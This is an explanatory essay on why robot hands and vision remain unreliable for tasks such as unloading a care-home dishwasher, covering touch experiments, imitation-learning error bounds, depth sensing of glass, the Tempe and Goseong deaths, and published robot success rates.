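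The volunteers gripped harder as the load increased, keeping the ratio of grip to load suited to the surface and only slightly above the minimum needed to prevent slipping. They started each lift with the grip that had suited the previous surface, then began to adjust it about 0.1 seconds after both fingers touched the object. If the object slipped anyway, the balance of forces changed within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, and the volunteers rarely noticed anything.

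In one variation, which resembles the glass caught on a prong, the experimenters attached a rubber band that pulled harder as the object rose, and the volunteers' grip tightened in proportion. But the volunteers were stretching the band slowly themselves and could anticipate the pull, so this was an easier test than a sudden snag would be.

The experimenters then numbed the thumb and index finger of three volunteers, whose grip stopped adapting to the surface. The volunteers could usually still lift the object when its surface was sandpaper or suede, but silk tended to slip, sometimes so badly that their fingers slid over the object while it stayed on the table. Their grip didn't automatically correct for the slipping. Eventually they succeeded by deliberately gripping harder, and they kept doing so for every surface, even when a lighter grip would have been enough.

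A robot without touch can copy this and grip every glass as if it were wet. That may work well for sturdy tumblers. It fails when the force needed to hold the slipperiest glass would break the most fragile one, because a robot that can't feel the difference can't tell how hard to grip.

The human hand is very densely supplied with touch nerves. *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand* (Johansson and Vallbo, 1983) estimates that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch units. Each unit is a single nerve fibre, and many fibres branch to several endings in the skin, so the figure is not a count of receptors, though people often quote it as one. The estimate is based on Johansson and Vallbo's earlier study, *Tactile sensibility in the human hand* (1979), for which they recorded from 334 units with needle electrodes in the nerves of conscious volunteers.

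A little over half of the touch-sensing units respond only while the pressure on the skin is changing, and the others keep firing for as long as the pressure lasts. Some detect vibrations of a thousandth of a millimetre. At the very tip of a finger, each square centimetre has about 210 units of the two types that register fine detail.

Johansson's laboratory also produced a pair of videos that roboticists like to show. In the first, as Brooks describes it, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numb, she fails several times to grasp a match, drops one and can't pick it up from the table, goes back to the box, and then fumbles to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lights it, taking about four times as long. She could see throughout and could still feel with the rest of her hand.

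The videos show one person doing one task, so the lifting experiment is better evidence, even though it had only three numbed volunteers. Oliver, a commenter on Brooks's essay who works on robot hands, was instead struck by how quickly the woman in the videos recovered. She had relied on touch all her life, yet she found a way to do without it in about 20 seconds. He expects that with practice she would have become about as good as before.

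Most robot hands are crude by comparison. Billard and Kragic wrote in 2019 that the most common type was still a pair of parallel jaws, usually with no extra sensing, and likened using one to picking things up with a numb thumb and index finger. Rigid fingers push an object aside if its estimated pose is slightly off, and may crush it if they press too hard. Force sensors in the fingertips help, but the robot cannot easily use them to work out exactly where it is touching the object. It also needs very frequent readings to catch a slip in time, and processing them leaves less computing power for camera images.

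A more human hand is harder to control because it can move in more ways. Goldberg points out that a rigid object has six degrees of freedom, one for each number in its pose, and that a hand with fingers brings the total to perhaps 20. If each degree of freedom could take only ten values, six would give a million combinations and 20 would give a hundred billion billion. According to Billard and Kragic, people also learn this control slowly, with children needing about three years to control each finger separately and another six to make contact as smoothly as adults do.

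### Brooks's argument about learning from video

If touch matters this much, it should also matter what a robot learns from. In September 2025 Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several lines of factory robots, argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. His main targets were Figure and Tesla, both of which had said they would train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras. His argument goes like this:

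1. Learning from huge amounts of data has transformed three fields: speech recognition, image labelling and language.
2. In all three, engineers first designed a way of presenting the data that kept what mattered. Speech systems typically receive sound in slices of about 25 milliseconds, split into frequency bands. Image systems got a network built to recognise a cat equally well in any part of the picture. Language models get text already divided into tokens.
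3. Engineers could do this because people had long been recording and sending speech, pictures and writing for other people to understand, and so knew which parts of the signal to keep.
4. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store, send and replay touch.
5. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
6. Video of people's hands therefore leaves out much of what a robot needs, and training on video alone will not make it dexterous.

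Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing, in addition to learning from the wrong data. A learned policy maps sensor readings directly to movements, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Johansson and Westling's recordings fit this idea rather well. Each lift had distinct phases, and numbing the volunteers' fingers made the change from gripping to lifting less distinct. They squeezed for up to a second before they began to lift.

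Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. But he has also built humanoids since 1992, and readers can check each premise of his argument.

The second premise is shaky. Many newer image models have dropped the specialised network that Brooks describes and learn from data more of the structure that it built in. Brooks could reply that some engineering remains, because these models still receive the picture as an orderly grid of patches, but the amount has shrunk as the data has grown. Also, the fact that three successes all had a carefully designed input doesn't prove that a fourth needs one.

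Premise 5 is well supported as a claim about people. The step from there to robots is where most of the replies come in.

One commenter on the essay points out that a robot need not have the same senses as a person and could use infrared, ultrasound or accelerometers. He had once built a model that inferred wrist and arm movements from computer mouse data alone. Brooks replies that he doesn't object to any of this and is arguing against learning from ordinary colour cameras alone. His conclusion is therefore much narrower than his essay's title, and we can infer little from it about a humanoid with force sensors in its wrists and touch sensors in its fingers.

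Another mentions a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replies that, from the videos he has seen, her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. His own test is reaching into a bag, recognising things by feel and pulling out the right one. *How predictive is grip force control* gives him some support. It examined grip without any bodily sensation and concluded that predicting the right force requires at least intermittent sensory feedback. Still, the care home needs a robot that can unload the dishwasher, not one that can do everything a nurse can do with her hands, and the woman's example shows that a lot of ordinary handling is possible without touch.

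Oliver bases his objection on robots, including his group's soft hand, which manipulates objects for long periods, under various disturbances, without sensing. The material gives way where a rigid finger would push, so the hand corrects many small errors mechanically. Oliver agrees with Brooks about humanoids and expects dexterity to ultimately need sensing, but his examples show that part of what touch does for people can be built into the fingers instead. Soft fingers alone still don't let a robot distinguish a wet glass from a dry one, though they may spread the pressure enough for it to squeeze both harder.

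The objection that should worry Brooks most is an analogy with language models. They became fluent from text alone, which surprised Brooks himself. Sceptics had said this was impossible because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. Perhaps enough video could similarly teach robots to use their hands. Video does contain some information about force, since a cushion dents and a slipping cup visibly moves, and Billard and Kragic cite work that infers contact forces from images. But the commenter who raises the analogy notes that nobody has as much data on dexterity as there is text on the internet, and that mistakes people tolerate in a chatbot would be disastrous in the physical world. Another problem is that a camera can detect a wet glass slipping only after it has started to move.

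Premise 4 describes a gap in technology that people are working to close. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which won a best paper award at a robotics workshop in 2025. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, parallel to their own hand and about 10 cm away. The robot's fingers copy the operator's, and touch sensors on the robot hand record what happens. The operator feels forces at the joints but not on the skin. (Brooks first wrote that they felt the touch itself, and corrected this after a reader's question.) The device gives a learning system movements and contacts recorded together, which video cannot. If such recordings became cheap and plentiful, premise 4 would no longer hold.

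The large-scale results of 2026 haven't settled whether robots need a sense of touch. The humanoid that Google DeepMind presented in July picks up a watering can, but the can has a big handle and doesn't break, so most people could pick it up in thick gloves, when they can feel very little. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* found in October that robots have less trouble moving the arm than working out what is hidden. This suggests that touch is not the only thing missing, but it doesn't show that robots can do without it.

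A more telling test would copy the trick with the silk and sandpaper. A robot trained only on video would be given glasses that look alike, some sturdy and slippery and others dry and fragile, so that no single grip force suits them all. If it could lift every glass without dropping or cracking any, Brooks would be wrong, at least about glasses. He predicts that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

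### How small errors grow

Even with better data, a policy's own small errors would still make it drift away from the demonstrations, a problem called covariate shift. In their 2010 paper *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get.

Suppose a task takes T commands, and each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. Let ε be the average chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's command, in situations that the demonstrator would have reached. At each step, then, the policy has on average a chance of at most ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in a situation its training never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. There are at most T of those. With T chances to make the first mistake and up to T bad steps after it, the expected extra cost is at most T × ε × T. Writing J for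 the expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the demonstrator, this is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Suppose picking up a glass takes 200 commands and the policy errs once in 10,000. If each mistake affected only its own step, the robot would average 0.02 bad steps per pick. The bound allows up to 4. Doubling the length of the task doubles that average to 0.04 but quadruples the bound to 16.

The bound describes the worst case, and real robots often do much better. If the fingers already surround the glass, a misplaced command may do no harm, because closing them brings the glass back to the middle. But the bound does show why a low error on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. Developers measure that error, ε, in situations that a competent person got into, so it doesn't measure what the robot does once it has nudged the glass against a bowl.

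DAgger addresses this by having an expert give the right commands for situations the robot reached by itself. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that this training can reduce the extra cost to roughly uTε. The term ε is the error in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

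How fast the bound grows with the length of the task, T, depends on u. If the gripper is 5 mm too far to the left, the expert can move it back, so u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if the glass is broken, the expert can't fix it, and the rest of the task may be lost. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. Corrective data is therefore most useful for mistakes the expert can still correct. The robot has to learn to avoid irreversible mistakes in the first place, and it learns more from an expert who steps in while the glass is tilting than from one who steps in afterwards.

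Developers can also reduce T. A policy that outputs movements in chunks of ten makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift, but it reacts more slowly. Johansson and Westling's volunteers corrected a slip in less than a tenth of a second. A robot halfway through a long chunk can't do that unless a separate, faster controller monitors its fingers.

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task repeatedly and a program scores the result. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the score. Because the robot learns from its own attempts, it gets practice in the situations its mistakes create, and it isn't limited to what a demonstrator could do through a clumsy remote control. But the score has to capture what people care about. If it counts only glasses that reach the shelf, a grip that leaves a hairline crack scores as well as one that does no damage.

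Practising on real glasses is slow and expensive. At one attempt a minute, 10,000 attempts take a week of non-stop work, and a robot that learns by trial and error how hard it may squeeze will break many glasses. Plastic beakers would be cheaper, but they have different friction and don't crack, so the robot would be practising a different task. Simulation avoids the breakages, and developers use it heavily, but Billard and Kragic warned in 2019 that simulators were not yet realistic enough for dexterous handling, and that realistic friction and deformation might not arrive any time soon. A robot trained in simulation learns a grip suited to whatever value of μ its developers chose. Varying that value during training makes the policy more tolerant, but developers still have to choose the range, and a glass with a film of rinse aid on it may fall outside that range.

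## Why recognising objects and people fails in a working robot

The care home's robot has to find a glass before it can grip it, and detect a resident before it can stop for them. Computers have labelled photographs well since 2012. The best models compared in *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on an image model from Meta, choose the right label for about 89% of the test pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection. But an ImageNet picture often shows a single object that somebody chose to photograph, and the computer only has to pick its name from a list of 1,000.

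A robot that recognises a glass still needs more information to know where to put its gripper. It needs the position and shape of the glass to within a few millimetres, some idea of what the glass is made of, and a warning if it starts to move. It has to work this out from wherever its camera is, and soon enough to act. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, a resident walking towards the robot at one metre per second is 30 cm closer by the time the robot has the result.

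*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) took networks trained on web photographs and tested them on images from iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In one test, an operator held an object close to the robot and then moved it away, and the network failed once the object was far off. People who photograph an object usually fill the picture with it, so few of the training photographs showed small, distant objects.

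### Glass and shiny surfaces

Most depth cameras either compare two views of a scene or project infrared light and measure what comes back. Both methods rely on the assumption that the light comes from the object's surface. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways glass breaks this assumption. Reflections leave holes in the depth image, where the camera has no reading. Refraction, the bending of light as it passes through the glass, can produce a reading for whatever is behind it. These false readings are harder to deal with because software can easily find a hole, but the distance to a plate behind a tumbler looks like any valid reading.

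Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) document a laboratory failure of this kind in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*. Using the camera's raw depth readings, their robot hand could not grasp a clear storage box at all. When a program used the colour image to fill in the missing depth, the hand succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. With a clear cup, the same change raised the number of successes from 12 in 20 to 16 in 20. These failures put nobody in danger, but clear boxes and cups are common in kitchens.

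Other groups report similar gains, though not for every object. *DCIRNet* (2025) reports that programs that look for grasps fail entirely on fully transparent objects because so much depth data is missing. Filling in that data improved a multi-fingered hand's success rate on transparent and reflective objects by 44%. In *HDCNet* (2025), a two-fingered gripper made five attempts at each of nine such objects. Filling in the depth data raised the number of successful grasps from three to five for a reflective foam board, but the gripper grasped a reflective box only once, with or without the added data. Five attempts are too few to estimate a reliable success rate for any one object.

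The best corrections are now accurate to within millimetres on average. On 23,524 test images of transparent objects, Fu and colleagues' method was off by an average of 6.8 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for the best of the other methods tested. The glass in the earlier collision example had 10 mm of clearance on each side, but the figures are not directly comparable, because a depth error runs along the camera's line of sight and its effect on the grip depends on where the camera is. The average also hides larger errors. The first estimates, which the method is designed to improve, can be wrong by a few millimetres at a thin rim and by tens of centimetres inside the glass. The method also needs an outline of the transparent object. The test data supplied one, but in the kitchen another program would have to find the glass first.

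### Hidden parts, odd angles and poor light

People can be partly hidden from the camera, just as a glass can be hidden behind a bowl. If a carer crouches behind the worktop to pick up a spoon, the camera may record only the top of her head and one hand. A colleague would know at once that somebody was there, but a detector trained mainly on people standing in full view may miss her because most of the features it relies on are hidden.

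Objects in a dishwasher also sit at angles that rarely appear in photographs, with mugs upside down and plates on edge. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered 3D models of objects in 12 random orientations each. Recognition was much worse in a random orientation than in the best of the 12, and the paper concludes that the recognition models it tested were "strongly overfit to standard views of objects". Some angles leave hardly anything to recognise. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examined nine widely used vision models, calls these viewpoints accidental and gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. A plate seen exactly edge-on is similar. The robot can move its camera and look again, but that takes time, and it first has to detect that the view is bad.

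Changes in light can spoil the image itself. Low sun through a kitchen window produces glare on steel, and a dim room produces a grainy picture. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage to ImageNet pictures. They compared networks ranging from AlexNet, which started the advance of 2012, to the ResNet family. The newer networks were much more accurate on clean pictures, but their relative robustness had hardly changed.

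### Unfamiliar objects and misleading backgrounds

An ordinary classifier has to choose from the labels it was trained on. If "gravy boat" isn't one of them, it might label a gravy boat "jug" with high confidence, because its scores only compare the labels it has. Designers can add a label for unknown objects, but then they have to decide what the robot should do when it encounters one.

Training also rewards any clue that helps predict the label, including the background. If nearly every kettle in the training photographs stands on a worktop, the worktop becomes evidence for a kettle. This clue works well on test photographs from the same source, so the test score doesn't reveal that the system relies on it. The clue stops working when the kettle is on the floor.

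In 2019 Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a collection of photographs meant to expose such habits. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) describes how paid online workers photographed everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Leading models of the time scored about 40 to 45% lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

Some of that drop had a simpler cause, which was clutter. ObjectNet photographs contain several objects, while ImageNet scenes often contain one (*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, 2022). In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), models did significantly better when they were given only the contents of a box drawn around each object they were supposed to name. A robot also has to deal with clutter, but without a person to draw boxes around the objects.

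### How far newer models have closed the gap

By 2025 most of the gap on ObjectNet had gone. *DINOv3* trained simple classifiers on ImageNet using the output of various large vision models, then tested the same classifiers on ObjectNet. It also tested whether the models could match a point on an object, such as the end of a handle, with the same point seen from another angle:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) | Points matched across views |
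|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 | 60.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 | 49.4% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 | 39.9% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 | 64.4% |

DINOv3 also had the best result in the comparison on ImageNet-C, with an error score of 19.6 against 24.1 for its predecessor. A detector built on DINOv3 did as well on COCO-O, a set of pictures with six kinds of distribution shift, as on the ordinary COCO pictures. But most of these shifts are changes of style, such as cartoons and paintings, which a kitchen robot will rarely meet.

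These results make the older claim that vision models perform very poorly outside ImageNet out of date, though the models still mislabel about one ObjectNet photograph in five. The last column is more worrying for robotics, because PEcore was the best at naming ObjectNet objects but matched only 39.9% of points across views. A robot approaching a mug needs to keep track of which part is the handle as its camera moves, and naming mugs well evidently doesn't guarantee that. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models could mark out objects from angles missing from their examples. The DINO family did best, but every model got worse as the viewpoint changed.

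*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have studied deliberate attacks on these models much more than ordinary image disturbances. Speed may also be a problem, because the DINOv3 scores above come from a version with 7 billion parameters, and a robot that needs an answer many times a second may have to use a smaller one.

### Which mistakes are dangerous

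All of these scores count each mistake equally, though some mistakes are more dangerous than others. A robot that takes a mug for a bowl may put it on the wrong shelf, but one that takes a knife for a spoon may hold the blade out towards somebody, and one that fails to detect a resident's hand in the rack may close the gripper on it. A model that became worse at detecting hands could still raise its average score by recognising crockery more accurately.

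Developers can usually make a detector miss fewer people by letting it react to weaker evidence, but it then raises more false alarms. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 864,000 frames in an eight-hour day. If 0.01% of those frames caused a false alarm, and each alarm caused a separate stop, the robot would stop about 86 times a day, and staff would soon want the detector made less sensitive.

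The average miss rate can also give a very wrong idea of how long a miss lasts. Suppose the detector misses a resident in 1% of frames, and the robot fails to stop only if the detector misses her in five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

But suppose all the misses have one cause, such as a blanket covering a resident in a wheelchair. The blanket is still there in the next frame, so the detector misses her again, and the chance of five misses in a row stays near 1%.

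Mixtures of the two are more likely. Let c be the share of frames in which a blanket covers the resident and the detector always misses her, and let r be the miss rate in all other frames. If the blanket stays in place for much longer than five frames, the chance of missing her five times in a row is approximately

c + (1 − c)r⁵

In every row of this table, the detector misses the resident in 1% of frames overall:

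| Misses caused by the blanket | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of them | 1 in 200 |
| All of them | 1 in 100 |

Even if the blanket causes only one in a hundred misses, it makes five misses in a row about a million times more likely than if misses were independent. The average alone isn't enough to tell which row applies. It could even come from 99 residents whom the detector always finds and one whom it never finds.

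Adding a second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons. Tan and colleagues filmed glass walls, mirrors and an aquarium tunnel with two depth cameras that work in different ways, and both lost large parts of the scene. (Certified person-detecting sensors can avoid some of these problems by reacting to anything in the way, without having to recognise it.)

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed what the software made of her. (Lidar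 measures distance with laser light.)

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
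| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It used its classification of her to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Each time her label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

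Even a correct label might not have been enough. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

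A rough estimate from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car could just have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly and braked at once when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres from her, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away, too close to stop within those limits.

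However, the NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash not as poor recognition but as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The other factors it named were weak state oversight and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

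Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This is good evidence that the changes addressed that crash. It is weaker evidence that the software would recognise a person in a wheelchair or one carrying a ladder, because the simulation repeated the accident that prompted the changes.

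### The death in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensors. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, pressed him against a conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest.

The first reports described a recognition failure. The Korea Times (2023), relaying a news agency that cited the police, wrote that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. asiae.co.kr gave the same explanation in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

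Within two days, the police gave a different account. In the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, the head of investigations at the local police station said the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered one and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second police official, who was not authorised to speak publicly, said this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". He said security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered the sensors. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried the same statements.

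The police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but they were still investigating possible defects and unsafe design. The man's injuries and the robot's job are well established, while the explanation involving the box comes from an unnamed official's early reading of a video. If the official was right, the sensors correctly detected a box, but the robot had no way to detect the man holding it.

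A death at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia has a firmer official explanation. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe, reports that a worker entered a fenced area while the robot still had power. He accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm moved and trapped him against steel rollers. The sensor couldn't distinguish a person from a load, and its signal started the arm. The same sensor would have been useful if its signal had stopped the arm.

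## How reliably robots handle objects today, and what a changed scene does

A robot that misjudges where a glass is fails the pick, and so does one that grips it too lightly. Both kinds of failure lower its success rate. For Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what AI systems can do, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, gathered the evidence on 14 robot tasks. They published their assessment in February and put each task into one of five categories:

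| Category | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish; watering plants; connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys |
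| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting parcels |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a few places or under restrictions | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and meet its safety and quality thresholds | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |

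Three of the 14 tasks mainly involve moving around, and all three had reached at least the pilot stage. Of the 11 that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had got that far. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

No robot could clean a kitchen from start to finish, and the care home's dishwasher is only one part of that job. Figure's humanoid had given the most complete dishwasher demonstration, working about 40% slower than a person. It moved glasses, bowls and plates but not forks, knives or other small cutlery, and Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen.

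### Success rates by task

The best reliability figures come from warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It can handle both books and bags of sweets. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such deployments are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These are informed estimates, not published counts.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, attempted a set of household challenge tasks, and its robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average. The tasks included turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, which the challenge's author had expected to require a sense of force that the company's robots lacked. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. This counts against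 Brooks's emphasis on touch, though the company had not shown the robot opening any locks other than those in its demonstrations. The robots also still failed about half the time, so the headline's claim that they "beat" the test does not mean they did the tasks reliably.

Several companies have since reported better results. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, an undated company announcement, describes robots that learned from demonstrations and then practised on real hardware by reinforcement learning. Humanoid says this raised the robots' success rate from 78% to 99% in lifting totes (open storage boxes) and from 80% to 98% in handing items to a person. The company's target is 99.9%. Remix Reality's *HMND 01 Alpha Humanoid Robot Completes Autonomous Logistics Trial at Siemens Factory* (2026) reports that one of Humanoid's robots moved 60 totes an hour for more than eight hours, with a success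 rate above 90%.

The last column of this table gives the number of failures in 80 attempts, which is one day's work for the care home's robot:

| Task | Success rate | Whose figure | Failures in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99% | Roboticists' estimates | Fewer than 1 |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | DYNA Robotics | 0.5 |
| Lifting totes with two arms | 99% | Humanoid | 0.8 |
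| Handing over items from a cluttered tote | 98% | Humanoid | 1.6 |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | About 95% | Figure | 4 |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Physical Intelligence | 4 |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | 75% | Physical Intelligence | 20 |
| Household challenge tasks | About 52% | Physical Intelligence | 38 |

Except in the first row, these are companies' own figures for tasks they chose themselves. Failures also differ in seriousness, since a badly folded napkin matters much less than a dropped glass.

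An average over household tasks depends heavily on which tasks it includes. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that humanoid robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. This need not contradict Physical Intelligence's 52% figure, because the company trained its robots specifically for the tasks they attempted, with under nine hours of data for most of them.

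Rivière and Denain's main warning is not to assume that a robot can handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining unless a company has shown that it can. They call this ability transfer, and few companies had shown it. The main exceptions were laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and had tidied homes that were not in their training data. But nobody had tested how a robot copes with a nearly full dishwasher compared with a nearly empty one.

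### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

A success rate from a single setting can't show which changes a robot tolerates. To find out, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same and run the task again. They mostly do this in simulation, because real robots are expensive and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out.

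Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which many models score above 90%. The table shows results for four of these changes, for π0 and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. One version has a camera on the robot's wrist and another watching the scene from outside, and the other version has only the outside camera.

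| | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Outside camera moved | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Lighting changed | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

On the unchanged tasks, the three score within three percentage points of each other. Moving the camera widens the gap to more than 40 points. Someone choosing between them by their scores on the unchanged tasks could not predict this.

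Fei and colleagues then looked into why some changes did so little harm. Adding irrelevant objects hardly affected π0 and four other models, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success rates. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised where the target usually was. The models coped with changes in light because they could rely on the wrist camera. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs with the outside camera blacked out, but almost never with both cameras blacked out.

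Rewording the instructions also seemed to do little harm, apparently because the robot made little use of them. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually still reached for the soup. A kitchen robot with this fault could reach for the knives it had always unloaded first, even after a carer had told it to leave them.

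Models from 2026 do better overall, but their weak points differ. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 once on each of 10,030 altered scenes from the LIBERO-Plus test. The model succeeded in 96.75% of runs on the original tasks and, without further training, 80.03% on the altered ones. Its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting, but only 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with a different starting pose. The paper warns that the kinds of change are not equally severe, so these differences don't prove what causes the failures.

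The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of runs across all the altered scenes, the best overall result in its comparison. It succeeded in 96.2% of runs from a different starting pose, the change that had hurt π0 most a year earlier, but in only 60.9% with the camera moved, about 15 points behind the best competitor. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) did slightly better with a moved camera (69.7%) than from a new starting pose (66.0%). The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera was moved.

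Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without naming the changes it is robust to. A robot that performs well under changed lighting may still fail if a cleaner knocks its camera.

Two of the most damaging changes are fairly easy to prevent in a real kitchen. An engineer can bolt the camera to the robot, check its alignment every morning, and have the arm begin each pick from the same pose. Keeping objects in the same place is much harder. Whoever loads the dishwasher decides where the glasses go. And if the robot parks 3 cm too far to the left, everything in the rack is 3 cm further to the right relative to the arm.

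### Clutter and collisions

The ordinary success rate also does not count objects the robot hits during a task. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated two-armed robot 80 tasks in an office, a study and two kitchens, and recorded collisions separately. It counted a collision if the robot shifted another object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than about 6 degrees, or kept pressing on fixed furniture with more than 10 newtons. Each model made 20 runs per task in a clean room and 20 with 6 to 15 extra objects, which the software placed where the arm would normally pass.

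| Model | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Success without a collision, clean | Success without a collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% |
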